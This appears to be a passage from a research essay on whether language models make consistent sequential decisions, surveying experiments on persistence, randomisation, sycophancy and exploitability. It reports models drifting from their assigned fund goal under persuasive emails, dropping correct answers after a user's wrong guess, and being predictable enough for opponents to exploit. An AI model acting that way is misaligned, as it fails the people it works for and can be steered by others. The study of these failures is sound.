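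Suppose a net with room for 33 animals contains 20 crabs, and the offers stay at two crabs or five fish a round. Finishing the crabs takes seven rounds, and so does filling an empty net with fish. If the fish offer rises to six, starting again with fish takes only six rounds, so the model should abandon its crabs. The model should consider the 20 crabs because they shorten the remaining work, but it should ignore how many rounds it took to collect them.

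The real offers changed gradually and sometimes jumped, so the researchers used a tree search to estimate how much a player would gain by abandoning the net. They then estimated how large this gain had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This threshold would be 0 for an ideal player, and a positive threshold means holding on too long. The average was 3.17 for people, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.67 for Qwen3 32B and 4.55 for GPT-5. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, abandoned the net too early, with a threshold of −1.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only ten of its 40 games, and only once in each.

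GPT-5 filled fewer nets because it persisted too much, averaging 36.7 compared with 38.6 for people and 39.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled only 34.1 nets, partly because it was worse at choosing what to switch to.

These thresholds compare each player with an ideal one, so they can't be used to determine whether the history caused the persistence. GPT-5 might stick with crabs because the transcript shows it choosing them nine times in a row, or because it misjudges how long a new net would take. In the second case, it would make the same mistake if it started with a net of 20 crabs and no record of earlier rounds, so its choice would be wrong but still separable.

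An experimenter could easily test whether the record of previous rounds affects the model's choices. Each prompt lists the contents of the net, the points scored and the rounds remaining separately from that record, so the experimenter could delete the record, keep everything else and compare the choices. Deleting the record would also remove some information about how offers change, so the experimenter could instead replace it with a neutral list of past offers that doesn't mention what anyone chose.

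Molinaro and colleagues ran a similar test in their main task, where models chose which of six potions to try to brew and then guessed the recipe. Most models picked the same potion twice in a row more often than people, who did so about 54 per cent of the time. When the researchers cut the record from as many as 188 trials to as few as 12, most models became worse at brewing, but their choice of potions hardly changed. So a summary of the record can be enough to predict one of a model's choices but not another.

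### How a record of past choices changes the next one

Unlike the history in the searching, investing and fishing tasks, the history in Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) could not give the models useful information. Foster told six models to choose one of two letters with stated probabilities, such as one half each, and had them do this ten times in a row. The prompt listed the model's earlier choices in one arm but not in the other. The letters and instructions were the same each time, and nothing depended on the result.

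When the probabilities were equal, the record made a large difference. Five of the models chose each letter about half the time, but only because they kept alternating. They switched letters from one choice to the next 80 to 99 per cent of the time, whereas independent random choices would switch about half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's 48. If each choice were a fair coin toss, about 12 sequences in 48 would.

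The tenth letter in Gemma 4's sequences was always the one that had appeared only four times in the first nine, so anyone who had seen those nine could have predicted it. When the instructions gave one letter a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. At unequal probabilities, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Nemotron instead almost always chose the more likely letter, with or without the record.

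The alternation is clearly history-dependent. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the user wants from the ten choices. Someone dividing ten patients between two treatments might be glad to get five in each group, but a customs officer choosing which shipments to inspect wouldn't want smugglers to predict the next one. According to Foster's prompt, every decision used the same stated probabilities, which fits the second purpose better. If the user cares about the overall balance, the earlier letters matter to the goal, and a separable agent could take them into account.

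A single earlier message from the user can also change what a model does. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user asked who had written a fictional work, suggested a wrong name, said they weren't sure and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points for six of the nine models that Xiao and Yu could analyse. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable change.

GPT-5.6 Luna was affected most, starting with its searches. It found a document supporting the right answer in 76 per cent of runs without the suggestion but only 20.5 per cent with it, apparently because it searched for the name the user had given. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened the right documents as often with the suggestion as without it, but was more likely to answer incorrectly when given the suggestion.

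A user's guess is some evidence about the answer, so a model that gives it some weight doesn't violate separability. Luna's problem was that it stopped finding the evidence that would have corrected the guess. When the experimenters added an instruction to look for evidence against the leading answer, Luna's accuracy rose by 30 points. The same instruction lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though it made the model open more of the opposing documents.

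### Assigned goals and stated plans

None of these experiments tests dynamic consistency, because the researchers never asked a model for a plan before it reached the choice. A model that keeps following a false trail might have planned to do so if someone had described the situation beforehand.

Tests of goal drift come closer, since they give the model a goal at the start and later check whether it still pursues that goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model one goal, such as maximising profit. Over the next 30 quarters, it received news stories and emails from shareholders and staff that favoured a different goal, such as cutting emissions. None told it to change its goal.

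The drift score is the fall in the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal. If the model invests 80 per cent that way without the messages and 60 per cent with them, the score is 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, so every model had largely stopped following its instructions. Drift varied widely with the model and the wording of the goal. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. These models are old, and current ones may behave quite differently.

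The shareholders' emails are also information. A human fund manager who hears from many unhappy shareholders might reasonably conclude that the owners want something different from the original instructions. The change is a failure only if those instructions override whatever the owners say later. Arike and colleagues assume that they do, which is often right for a system that strangers can send messages to. But this is an assumption about who has authority over the model, and it doesn't follow from separability or dynamic consistency.

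In another version, the instructions told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell the polluting stocks. All the models drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. The model seems to have failed to carry out a plan, but the plan was the user's, and we don't know whether the model would have chosen it. The model's options also differ between the two conditions, because it starts the second phase with a portfolio full of polluting stocks and the baseline with an empty one. The researchers reran first phases that ended with less than 95 per cent of the portfolio in those stocks, so the results apply to models that had followed the temporary goal very closely.

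An experimenter could adapt the five-arm design to this fund. For the planning question, they would ask the model to choose in advance what to buy if shareholders later complain about profits. To present the choice alone, they would start a new chat with the same instructions, portfolio, prices and latest email, but none of the earlier trades.

Foster found that a model's choice can depart from its own reasoning within a single reply. He had models play a game in which the best strategy is to choose actions at random in certain proportions, and he read a sample of 68 replies. The sample included 48 replies from Gemma 4, from Qwen3.8 and from Haiku in one of the game's two roles. In all 48, the model worked out the right proportions and then argued for one action. A single action is compatible with a random strategy, but in most versions of the prompt Gemma 4 picked the same action in all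 40 runs. Working out a strategy isn't the same as preferring to follow it. To test for that preference, someone would have to ask the model, before it chose, whether it wanted to be bound to those proportions.

### Profiting from predictable choices

The game also shows how an opponent could make money from a model whose preferences contain no cycle. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. In one version, Column gets $200 for Top-Right or Bottom-Left and $100 otherwise. Row gets $800 for Top-Left, $200 for Bottom-Right, and $100 otherwise.

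Row should choose Top half the time, whatever the size of the large prize, because Column then averages 150 dollars with either choice. If Row always chooses Top, Column can get 200 dollars by always choosing Right. With reasoning turned on, all six models chose Top in at least 95 per cent of replies when the large prize was 800 dollars. In an earlier experiment, 96 per cent of people did the same.

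When the models could also request random numbers, only those that did so played better. Haiku drew a number in nearly every game and came close to the ideal strategy. Gemma 4 drew one in only 7 per cent of the games where a large prize made Top tempting. When the task was simply to choose a letter with a stated probability, all six models drew a number almost every time, and their choices then closely matched the probabilities. The main difficulty in the game was therefore deciding to randomise.

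To estimate what an opponent could gain, Foster used half of each model's replies to work out the opponent's best response and the other half to measure how much that response would earn. This keeps chance patterns in the replies from inflating the estimate. Even with random numbers available, the opponent would earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than it should against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Foster found no reliable gain against Haiku and Luna.

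No opponent played these games. Every reply came from a new chat, so the gains measure how predictable a model is from one chat to the next. An opponent could study a model in their own account and then use what they learned against someone else's agent running on the same model. The forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar priced as bets, and the portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster checked for cycles, also came from separate prompts. These results don't show whether a model becomes easier or harder to exploit as a conversation goes on, with its earlier losses in the transcript.

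A model that always chooses Top needn't have inconsistent preferences either. If it believes there is more than a one-in-eight chance that Column will choose Left, Top has the higher expected payoff, so choosing Top maximises its expected utility. Its mistake is about the opponent, much as the person who sold the umbrella was mistaken about the weather. But the user still loses money: against an opponent who always chooses Right, the user gets 100 dollars a game, whereas Row would average 187.50 dollars if both players followed the ideal strategy.
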